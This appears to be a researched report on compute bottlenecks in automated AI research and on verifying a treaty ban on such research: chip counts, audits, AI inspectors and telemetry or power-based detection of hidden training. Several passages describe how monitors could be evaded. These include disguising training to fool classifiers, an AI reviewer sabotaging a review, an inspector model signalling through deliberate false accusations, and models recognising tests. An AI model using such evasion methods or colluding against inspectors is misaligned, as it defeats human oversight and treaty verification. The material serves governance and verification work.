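The evidence for this is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (individual weights), and the curves extend far beyond the compute the researchers used. They found that the two changes would still account for most of the gain if the measured difference between the curves were off by 25 percent in either direction. But LSTMs might have scaled better if anyone had tuned them as carefully as Transformers, and the study stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

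Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* by dividing innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. In their tests on small models, the compute-independent changes gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold at both model sizes. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones, so a researcher with only a small cluster might have discarded them.

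By Barnett's figure, the Transformer was among the innovations on the list that took the least compute to develop, even though it was the most scale-dependent. It already beat its rivals at the size its inventors could train, so they didn't need to know how much better it would get. The rule for dividing compute was harder to get right at small scale. A 2020 version was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. The 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, took about 10²³ FLOP of experiments, some 2,600 times as much as the Transformer paper. If future progress depends on ideas that need experiments at large scale, a limit on compute would slow research as well as training, and Gundlach and colleagues think it might do so substantially.

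### Does compute limit automated research?

These studies describe research by people. If AI systems supplied almost unlimited research labour, progress might speed up enormously, or it might stall because the new researchers were all waiting for chips to test their ideas. Economists describe the choice with a production function, a formula for the output that a mix of inputs can produce. The version in Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, is:

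F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, K is research compute, L is cognitive labour by people or AI systems, and γ is the weight on compute. The formula assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can replace missing experiments. If σ is below 1, research needs both inputs, and adding only labour eventually stops helping. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), so more labour always helps but by less each time.

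Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If firms buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to chip prices, compute and labour must be good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58. But larger models may need larger experiments, so they also measured compute as the number of experiments it allows near the size of a frontier run. That gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more of these large experiments.

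The data cannot show which of these estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, which undermines the second estimate in particular. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's compute for research and development went to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

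Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, argues that compute will limit progress only at a late stage, if at all. The sceptical case relies on estimates from other industries of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. For American manufacturing σ is about 0.7, which would cap AI progress at roughly six times its present speed, however many AI researchers were added. Davidson finds such a low ceiling hard to believe. The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster.

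The note also argues that research needs experiments rather than chips. A method that halves the compute needed for training also doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the scale of frontier training runs count, and that better methods don't make more of those possible. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good reply to the claim that such experiments are indispensable, but a weaker one to the claim that they help a lot, because research spending grew quickly over the same decade and may have made up for their scarcity.

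Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite compute bottlenecks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the evidence on compute as mixed. The limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody has established whether they must.

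How much a verifier who can see only chips learns from counting them depends on σ. The figures in the table come from the formula with equal weights on compute and labour, and they leave out the loss from researchers duplicating each other's work.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour and the same chips | Ceiling with unlimited labour | What a chip count tells the verifier |
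|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's estimate for frontier experiments) | No change | No change | The pace of research |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | A close upper limit on the pace |
| 0.71 (American manufacturing) | 5 times | 6 times | An upper limit, within a factor of six |
| 0.83 (low end of Forethought's range) | 10 times | 32 times | A loose upper limit |
| 1 | 32 times | None | Some guide to the pace, but no limit |
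| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute) | 330 times | None | Little, unless the labour also runs on chips |

In the version with frontier experiments, the number of experiments is research compute divided by the size of a frontier training run. If a treaty froze the size of those runs but let research compute grow, developers could run more frontier-scale experiments every year, and research would speed up despite the cap.

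### When the researchers run on chips

When humans do the research, a verifier can look for people as well as hardware. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people do work that matters to frontier AI, and few of them could push the frontier forward. A secret project would have to recruit from this group, and people might notice who had left.

Automation turns that labour into inference. Whitfill and Wu write the labour available to a developer as:

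L = H + (A × K_inf) / c

H is human labour, K_inf is the compute used to run AI researchers, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and c is the compute needed to run one copy. A developer can add AI researchers by assigning more chips to them, without hiring people whose former colleagues might notice they had left. Hidden research still needs chips, even in the last row of the table. But the number of researchers per chip grows with A, so if efficiency tripled in a year, the same hidden chips would run three times as many researchers, and a verifier would have to reassess a cluster it had correctly judged harmless the year before.

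A project may still need a few people for work the agents cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how far a few people can stretch. If AI systems can do a share α of research tasks, then even with unlimited compute:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is human labour alone, and σ, which must be below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If σ is 0.5, five people could do the work of 20 if AI systems handled half the tasks, and of 500 if they handled 90 percent. The number of human witnesses a secret project must have therefore depends largely on the last few tasks that can't be automated.

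Some developers publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems, but not on how much compute those systems use. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on the share of research spending that goes to inference and found none.

More thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setup, the model had to keep generating text after starting an experiment until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) or the experiment had finished. The model found more valuable improvements when it used more tokens. This supports a σ well above zero, at least for the tasks in the test.

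Agents are not yet experts, however. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up a small training run that people had already heavily optimised, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People had needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% improvement, and most of that time went on ideas that failed. The models could spend between $0 and $3,300 before further gains cost more than they would from a person. Newer models have since overtaken these six, but the test shows why an agent can't simply be counted as a researcher.

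Choosing between ideas may be harder than producing them. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two participants said that AI systems could easily produce many ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter a great deal.

### A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips

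Suppose a state hides 1,000 H100s and already holds the weights of a model that can do research tasks. It uses half the chips to run agents and half for experiments. Assume that each inference chip generates 1,000 tokens a second by serving many agents at once, and that a working agent produces 50 tokens a second. The number of agents is then:

500 chips × 1,000 tokens per second ÷ 50 tokens per second = 10,000 agents

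The throughput is an assumption and depends heavily on model size and how much text each agent must keep in context. At 100 tokens a second per chip, the cluster would run 1,000 agents. Chan and colleagues offer a rough check. They calculate that one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. If that developer has about a million H100-equivalents, 500 chips would support the equivalent of roughly 1,000 researchers or more.

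So the project would have plenty of labour but could run relatively few experiments. At 30 percent of full speed, the other 500 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a day, enough for 13 research projects of 10²¹ FLOP each. Split equally among 10,000 agents, the chips would give each agent 72 minutes a day on one H100. The agents could produce 43 billion tokens a day, or about 16,000 stretches of 200,000 tokens for each of those 13 projects, so they would have to spend most of their thinking on choosing what to test.

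This is still a lot of compute by the standards of past research. The 500 chips could repeat all the reported experiments in Barnett's catalogue, which total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in under four months. They couldn't also repeat the failed experiments that Barnett left out in that time, since those may have used several times as much compute.

With this cluster, the project would struggle to find out what works in a frontier model. A trial at one percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would occupy all 500 experimental chips for 11 weeks, so the project could run only four or five a year, with no other experiments. The full run would take all 1,000 chips more than ten years. The project might therefore discard ideas that look bad in small models but would look promising in large ones, and keep others that stop working as models grow.

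The project would also have trouble combining its successes. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the innovations they tested, they got a 21.7-fold gain, but training with all of them at once gave only 7.9-fold. If ten thousand agents each reported a small improvement, the project would have a great many combinations to test and few chips to test them on.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how AI agreements hold up over time, assumes that research speeds up with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the chips doubles the pace. Compared with a developer that has 100,000 research chips and an equally capable AI system, the hidden project has one percent of the compute and would move at a tenth of the speed. In two years it would make about ten weeks of that developer's progress, which most parties to a treaty could probably tolerate. But the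 paper also assumes that AI systems better than the best human experts do research ten times as fast as systems that have only automated machine learning engineering. A hidden project that started with the stronger kind of system would therefore keep pace with a developer that had the weaker kind and a hundred times as many chips. The square root and the factor of ten are assumptions, not measurements, so the example is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting dates.

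Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing data centres below a certain size. A site like this is a tenth of that size, so finding it would depend on chip records, informers and intelligence agencies. Spreading a large trial over several such sites would help with validation but would mean hiding more places.

However, the project's owner may not need to hide the validation. If the owner is a state that also runs declared data centres, it could test ideas from the hidden cluster there, where a trial of 10²⁴ FLOP would be one experiment among many. The verifier could see the chips doing that work, but would have to recognise the experiment and ask where the idea came from.

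## A treaty ban on AI research and 28 ways to check it

A verifier can ask where an idea came from only if the treaty limits research as well as training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, has drafted such a treaty to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people go on using the AI they already have. This is the strict draft whose 16-chip limit Rahman used to simulate evasion. Scher and colleagues think the plan would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will does not exist.

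### What the draft limits

The chip rule covers every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if fast links join them or if they share a job. Each country has 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into facilities that foreign inspectors can visit. It must list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, update the list every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a few dozen chips may have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

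Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. For models that already existed when the treaty began, the ban on further training starts at 10²³, because many of their weights are public and governments can only limit how much people improve them. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so owners of unregistered chips could train small models but would find a forbidden run impractical.

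These limits would become less effective if research continued. Scher and colleagues also assume that methods improve threefold each year, and at that rate about two H100s could do the work of 16 after two years. A single invention as important as the Transformer could have a similar effect without warning, and a new kind of AI might need few chips from the start.

The draft treaty restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many sites, better AI chip designs, and better ways to manufacture AI chips. A research division within the treaty's technical body classifies this work as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists may continue controlled research if their government monitors it and lets the division review it. Nobody may carry out, fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Applied work such as drug discovery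 remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance AI's general abilities.

The draft rests on Scher and colleagues' judgement that the AI models of August 2025 were not clearly able to do much to advance superintelligence just by running, so a treaty could let people use them and concentrate on stopping new training. Scher and colleagues wrote that if AI systems could already automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control inference too, which would take more invasive checks. OpenAI has since released a model that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement, so a treaty signed now would probably need those checks.

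### Three kinds of violator

Scher's June 2026 paper uses the draft as a framework to examine how governments could check compliance with its research ban. It considers three kinds of potential violator. The first is a state with a secret project, expert security and perhaps hidden data centres. The second is an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which the verifier knows about and which generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group, which would probably progress slowly unless it found a new approach.

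Criminal penalties would do much to deter companies and academics, but not a government's own project, since its police would not enforce the ban against it. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

The 28 mechanisms fall into four groups. Within each group, Scher lists them roughly from most to least promising.

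| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown targets; interviews; international search warrants; leaders' public insistence on compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; advance review of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in model ability; controlled workplaces |
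| Declared chips (5) | Review of training for novel methods; monitoring of inference content; review of training data; monitoring of chips for forbidden experiments; chips that run only approved models |
| Non-proliferation (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; securing algorithms and data |

Five of these make violations less likely but don't produce evidence, so they are not verification in the usual sense. They are the three non-proliferation measures, educating researchers, and having leaders publicly insist on compliance. The ranking is informal, and Scher presents the paper as early work.

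### Informers and intelligence agencies

Whistleblowers come first among the ways to find covert projects. The precedent is the American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty also offers asylum to informants and their families and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. But a secret state project may produce no fine to share, so the coalition would need another source for the reward. Automating the research also leaves fewer people who could inform.

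Interviews could reach people who would not come forward themselves. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff. The draft allows a researcher's home state to oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. This protection is reasonable, but a researcher who knew of a secret state project would have to reveal it in front of that state's officials.

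Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, trace payments for chip rentals and recruit people close to a project. From the SALT I treaty of 1972 to New START, arms-control agreements have authorised states to monitor each other this way and forbidden them to interfere with the monitoring. It works best when an agency knows whom to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to frontier work is probably in the hundreds. The head of Amazon's AGI research lab said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model. An agency might well notice if 50 such people stopped publishing and moved to the same city.

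Agencies have more trouble finding a project they do not already suspect. A nuclear programme needs mines, reactors or enrichment plants, but the only distinctive physical input to AI research is chips, and it needs relatively few. Rogue academics may be easier to find, since some would publish their results out of conviction. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and a treaty body could do the same for AI.

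### Inside declared laboratories

Verifying a known developer is difficult because of the volume of work. Scher's preferred method is AI-assisted code review, in which an AI system screens all production and research code, and possibly experiment logs and documents. It reports only what bears on the treaty, such as a program that implements a new training algorithm. Developers could adapt some of the automated tools that programmers already use to look for bugs and security flaws. The inspectors would still need evidence that the AI reviewer saw all the code every time, that it was competent and not sabotaging the review, and that nobody had manipulated it into approving something forbidden.

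Resident auditors have a longer history. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full time at every American nuclear power plant to observe daily operations. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic were a voluntary, temporary version of this. A laboratory is harder to audit than a power plant because its work changes more from day to day. The 10,000 agents in the earlier example would also write 43 billion tokens a day, or roughly 32 billion words. If a person can read 120,000 words in a working day, reading it all would take about 270,000 people. Auditors at an automated laboratory would therefore have to rely on software to read the output, and would be more useful for asking staff what a project is for and checking that the software receives all the records.

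The auditors' nationality matters too. AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication, analysed inspection arrangements in past treaties and found that states inspect each other directly in 95 percent of bilateral agreements. Treaties with many members use inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral ones. The draft aims for worldwide membership but has the United States and China supply the auditors. A French or Indian company would have to admit staff from the governments of its two largest competitors. A neutral body would take longer to set up, but its findings would be harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

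Several cheaper measures would produce weaker evidence. A company could submit statements from five or more employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is happening, much as American executives certify their firms' accounts, but Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent cheat. Outside testers could look for models that improve faster than the permitted work would explain. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its training inputs, and newer models increasingly recognise tests, so a surprising score is only a reason to investigate.

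### Reviewing code and conversations on declared chips

Inspectors would review the code for training runs in declared data centres for methods that were not publicly known before the treaty, to stop a state from using those centres to test ideas developed on a hidden cluster. Under the draft, runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. An unexplained new technique would then be evidence of forbidden research elsewhere, even if the verifier could not locate it. Scher considers this code review especially valuable because it could stop a covert project from scaling up its discoveries.

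Nobody has run such a review between rival states. The closest precedent the draft cites is the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and the information needed to interpret it. AI experiments are much more frequent than missile tests were. A developer with 100,000 H100s running at 30 percent of full speed performs about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, enough for about 260 runs at the 10²² FLOP threshold. Under the draft, an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve each run in writing.

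Training runs below the draft's threshold would escape review, and half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed a tenth of that threshold or less. Scher allows for a stricter version that covers all training on declared clusters. Software would have to do most of the reviewing, which would bring back the problems of AI-assisted code review. Even then, a project could apply its new methods on its own hidden chips.

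The approved list also leaves out methods that do not change a model's weights, such as better prompts. Organising a group of agents better could make an existing model a more productive researcher without any training for an inspector to review. The draft's notes count improved inference algorithms as restricted research, but the verifier would have to find them by other means.

One possible check is to monitor the content of inference. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, would scan the instructions that people and agents give a model, its use of software tools and its answers, and flag forbidden research. AI companies already run classifiers to catch requests for help with biological weapons. Scher expects it to be easy to add AI research to the prohibited uses, but very hard to prove to outsiders that the classifier covers all inference. Users can also disguise their requests,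 and even undisguised requests may be ambiguous. An engineer working on a hospital's image-recognition model, for example, may need much the same code as an agent testing a new training method.

### AI inspectors

Any system that reads a developer's code and conversations has access to its most valuable secrets. An AI system could in principle read this material, report only whether a rule was broken, and forget the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a model trusted by both sides would be very useful for checking complex claims without disclosing secrets, but that this approach depends on favourable developments in AI.

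*Auditor in a box* describes a working prototype. The two parties first write and sign a plan that sets out what data the inspector will receive, what questions it will answer and what it may report. An openly available model then acts as the inspector, running in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The processor issues a signed fingerprint of the code inside, so either party can check that the inspector is running the agreed plan. The prover encrypts its data so that only this environment can open it.

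The plan can limit the report to one bit, a yes or a no. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so even a manipulated model can release only one bit per run. If the inspector flags something innocent, the prover can submit further evidence or propose another question that would settle the matter, and the inspector considers the appeal inside the sealed environment. A public ledger records every appeal and rejection, which would expose a party that kept changing its evidence until something passed. The prototype has run only example plans, and its developers do not recommend it for regular use.

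Other systems address parts of the problem. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a signed hash of the model's weights to show each party which model ran. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), the inspector can call tools to explore the prover's files, and anyone can examine the inspector's source code.

The prover has to trust that the inspector will not leak secrets or make false accusations, and the verifier has to trust that it will not miss a violation. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) sets three conditions: the system keeps no memory of what it has read, strict controls limit its inputs and outputs, and the model is trustworthy and capable enough for the task. Engineers can check the first two largely by examining the code. The third is harder to check because nobody can yet show from a model's weights that it has no hidden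 behaviour.

Both sides can test an open model as much as they like, but the prover can also practise on a private copy until it finds an input that fools the inspector. A secret model prevents this, but one side has to build it. A commenter on *Auditor in a box* pointed out that such a model could pass information through its mistakes, for example by making a false accusation only when it found that the laboratory used a certain technique. The commenter suggested using five models from five countries and reporting only the majority verdict, so that three would have to collude.

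Hardware is another obstacle, because both sides would have to trust an AI inspector's processor as well as its model. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms-control talks, because each feared the other's spies would tamper with it.

Even a perfect inspector can judge only the data it receives. An article in Lawfare explains how privacy-preserving computation can convince one party that the right program ran on another's private data. But this does not prove that the other party submitted all its data. A laboratory could submit a thousand honest experiment logs and leave out the log of a forbidden experiment. The prototype's developers propose that human auditors with broad access return regularly to check that the inspector is still connected to the laboratory's real systems.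 Under this arrangement, auditors would see less confidential material, but the laboratory would still have to let them in.

According to War on the Rocks, better AI analysis also lets a verifier infer more about matters outside the treaty. Domestic opponents of an agreement could use uncertainty about how much a verifier might learn to demand more assurance. A one-bit report limits what the inspector can reveal, but auditors and other monitors would still produce information that better software could analyse.

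### Researchers that can be copied

The draft's plan depends partly on human experts being scarce. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher called verifying the research ban one of the treaty's weak points, even with human researchers. If AI systems did most of the research, a verifier would have to detect whether anyone was using a model for AI development, which Scher considered a much harder problem. Anyone with the weights can copy an AI researcher, and a small one may run on consumer hardware.

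However, a declared laboratory can record far more of what AI researchers do than of what human researchers do. Human researchers think privately and talk in corridors, but a laboratory can save every instruction an agent receives, every experiment it starts and every token it writes. At four bytes per token, the 43 billion tokens that 10,000 agents write in a day would take up about 170 gigabytes, less than many laptops can hold. Scher notes that intensively monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Automated research could therefore be easier to check than human research if the laboratory cooperated, gave the verifier access and could show that no agents were running outside the logging system.

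The non-proliferation measures aim to keep research-capable AI away from covert projects. Scher suggests that a treaty could cap computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data and ban models that score above a set level on tests of AI research. These rules might prevent new research models, but nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and capable research models already exist. A treaty would then depend on stopping the weights of those existing models from spreading, and Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state.

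### Who decides what counts as forbidden

Scher's catalogue does not say which research to ban, so a classifier or code reviewer would have no rule to enforce. The draft treaty does define banned work, but by its effects, such as training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Researchers often cannot predict whether a method will do this. The Transformer began as a better way to translate text, which looks like a specific application, and became the basis of nearly all language models. Requiring researchers to register their plans would alert an inspector to such projects, but the inspector would also have to predict their effects.

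In the draft, each member country has a representative in the research division, which interprets and changes the categories. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, can each veto the technical body's decisions. If a delay would be dangerous, the body's director can immediately change the boundary of restricted research for up to thirty days. Some such power is probably necessary, because AI agents may produce methods that no drafter anticipated. But work could then become illegal overnight, through a decision that most of the countries bound by it could not veto.

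The approved list of techniques avoids much of this difficulty because an inspector only has to check whether a method is on the list, not predict where it will lead. But harmless new methods are forbidden on large runs until someone approves them, so the list would restrict legitimate developers to make the verifier's job easier.

The legal precedents are unsettled. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 classified information about nuclear weapons by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the Act's rule violated free speech. Court challenges to US controls on cryptography also ended without a binding national ruling.

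### Surveillance and harm to ordinary research

The methods that would catch forbidden research could also help a government control its scientists. Scher lists political repression, suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and leaks of secrets among the risks. The methods range from whistleblower channels, which are the least intrusive, to monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secured rooms without personal phones, stings and lie detectors. American intelligence agencies require polygraph tests, although scientists have not shown that the tests are a reliable way to screen staff.

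Scher and colleagues reply that building superintelligence without a treaty poses a greater authoritarian risk, because one to ten people might control a technology that gave them unrivalled power. They add that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close and someone could control it. If it is distant, the treaty would definitely impose surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The proposed safeguards would also be weakest in countries where courts and journalists cannot challenge the agency that keeps the list of researchers.

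The ban would burden many more people than the hundreds thought critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scientists who faced prison for misjudging a vague boundary would probably avoid work near it, including safety work that uses the same methods. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but each would need a decision from the technical body. Governments could also pay researchers to move to other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

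### Secret data centres

Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. A covert project could use one both to run experiments and to run the AI systems that design them.

The draft sets a legal limit of 16 H100s, but Scher and colleagues, like Koopmanschap and Barten, doubt that governments could reliably find sites much smaller than 10,000 H100s. A hidden site with 1,000 undeclared H100s running at 30 percent of full speed could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days.

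States would also have years to prepare while the treaty was negotiated, longer than the 120 days the draft allows for registration. In the 2025 talk, Scher worried that the United States and China might each set aside some chips before inspectors arrived and recruit a few top scientists for a secret project. Suspecting the other of doing the same would be reason enough, even if neither intended a race.

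Either state could request a challenge inspection of a site it suspected in the other. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. But the Council decides by consensus, and the United States and China are its only initial members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one. A veto would at least make the other side more suspicious. The draft also supports each country's own intelligence work by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects.

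Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are, for now, the most promising ways to find hidden sites. Inspectors at declared data centres can still slow a covert project by denying it the largest clusters, but only if they can recognise an experiment among the chips' ordinary work.

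## Recognising research from the behaviour of monitored chips

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to recognise the work that declared chips are doing. Workload classification infers the type of work from outside signals. Detailed workload verification checks particular facts about a job without giving the verifier the job's code or data.

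In July 2026 MIRI's technical governance team took three systems of these kinds to a workshop in Seoul. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes one that detects training without reading what is on the chip, one that monitors the data going in and out of a cluster, and one that reproduces a model's outputs exactly. Their designers wanted to catch hidden training and false records, which is easier than catching forbidden research with the same evidence.

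### Detecting training from a chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips constantly measure their own condition. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings, recorded once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. Taking the readings does not slow the chip, and they contain no code, data or weights.

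The two researchers made 1,404 recordings of 162 workloads on nine chip models. Training accounted for 867 recordings, inference for 352, and other work such as physics simulation and cryptocurrency mining for 185. Software cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window, such as how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of simple decision trees, labelled each window as training or something else.

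This works because training requires more computation than inference. In both, the chip passes text forward through the model, but in training it then runs a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a text therefore uses about three times as much energy as reading it. Someone hiding training can spread the energy use over time or train less, but can't avoid the backward pass.

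The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate. It identified 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training. On undisguised work, its accuracy stayed above 99 percent even for a chip model that was not in its training data.

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they disguised training and retrained the classifier to catch the disguises. After it had seen examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. But a real evader would use a new one, so they also tested the classifier on each of the 20 families of disguise after training it on the other 19. It caught 92.2 percent of the disguised training on average, but less than 90 percent in five families. The worst result, 42.6 percent, came when the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked and mixed small updates to a few weights into a stream of inference.

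Disguises that spread training over several chips did much worse because the chips also had to exchange data, and at least 99.6 percent were caught. This is encouraging for catching large runs but less useful for catching research, since many experiments fit on one chip, where disguise works best.

The method also depends on authentic readings. An operator who controls the software can replace the real readings with a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the chips have tamper-proof sensors, signed readings and protected monitoring software, and leave building such chips to hardware engineers.

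### Power meters outside the operator's control

A verifier could instead measure the chips' power from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the weights, a quieter phase than the rest. The four methods they tried for disguising training cut its speed by 28 to 69 percent. However, they recorded inference only while the chip read prompts, not while it wrote answers, and a verifier would need a probe on every chip it wanted to watch.

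One power meter might cover a whole building. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked this rhythm with a method that astronomers use to search for gravitational waves. Their detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows, but over a full day the detector caught 87 percent of the runs. In a small trial, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93 percent more compute.

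All the power data came from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the inference part of it. An operator could also hide the rhythm with energy storage between the chips and the meter, which some data centres may install anyway to protect the grid. The meter detects a rhythm whatever its cause, so permitted fine-tuning could set it off, as could a large batch of evaluations, which developers run all the time.

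### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

The verifier uses sensors to learn what kind of work the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check that no results of undeclared work have left the building.

Inspectors make sure that every connection to the outside passes through a gateway device. To remove places where the prover could hide a message, the device replaces the arbitrary numbers in the address labels of data packets with random ones that both sides generated together, and it releases the packets on a fixed schedule. It then computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier, while the prover stores the full data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the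 computation to check whether the declared inputs produce the recorded outputs.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover a copy of all the data the verifier receives, so the prover can confirm that the data contains only hashes. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the prover has not altered the hashes.

Storing the records would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips running models for customers would produce at most 1,260 petabytes of records a year. The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre.

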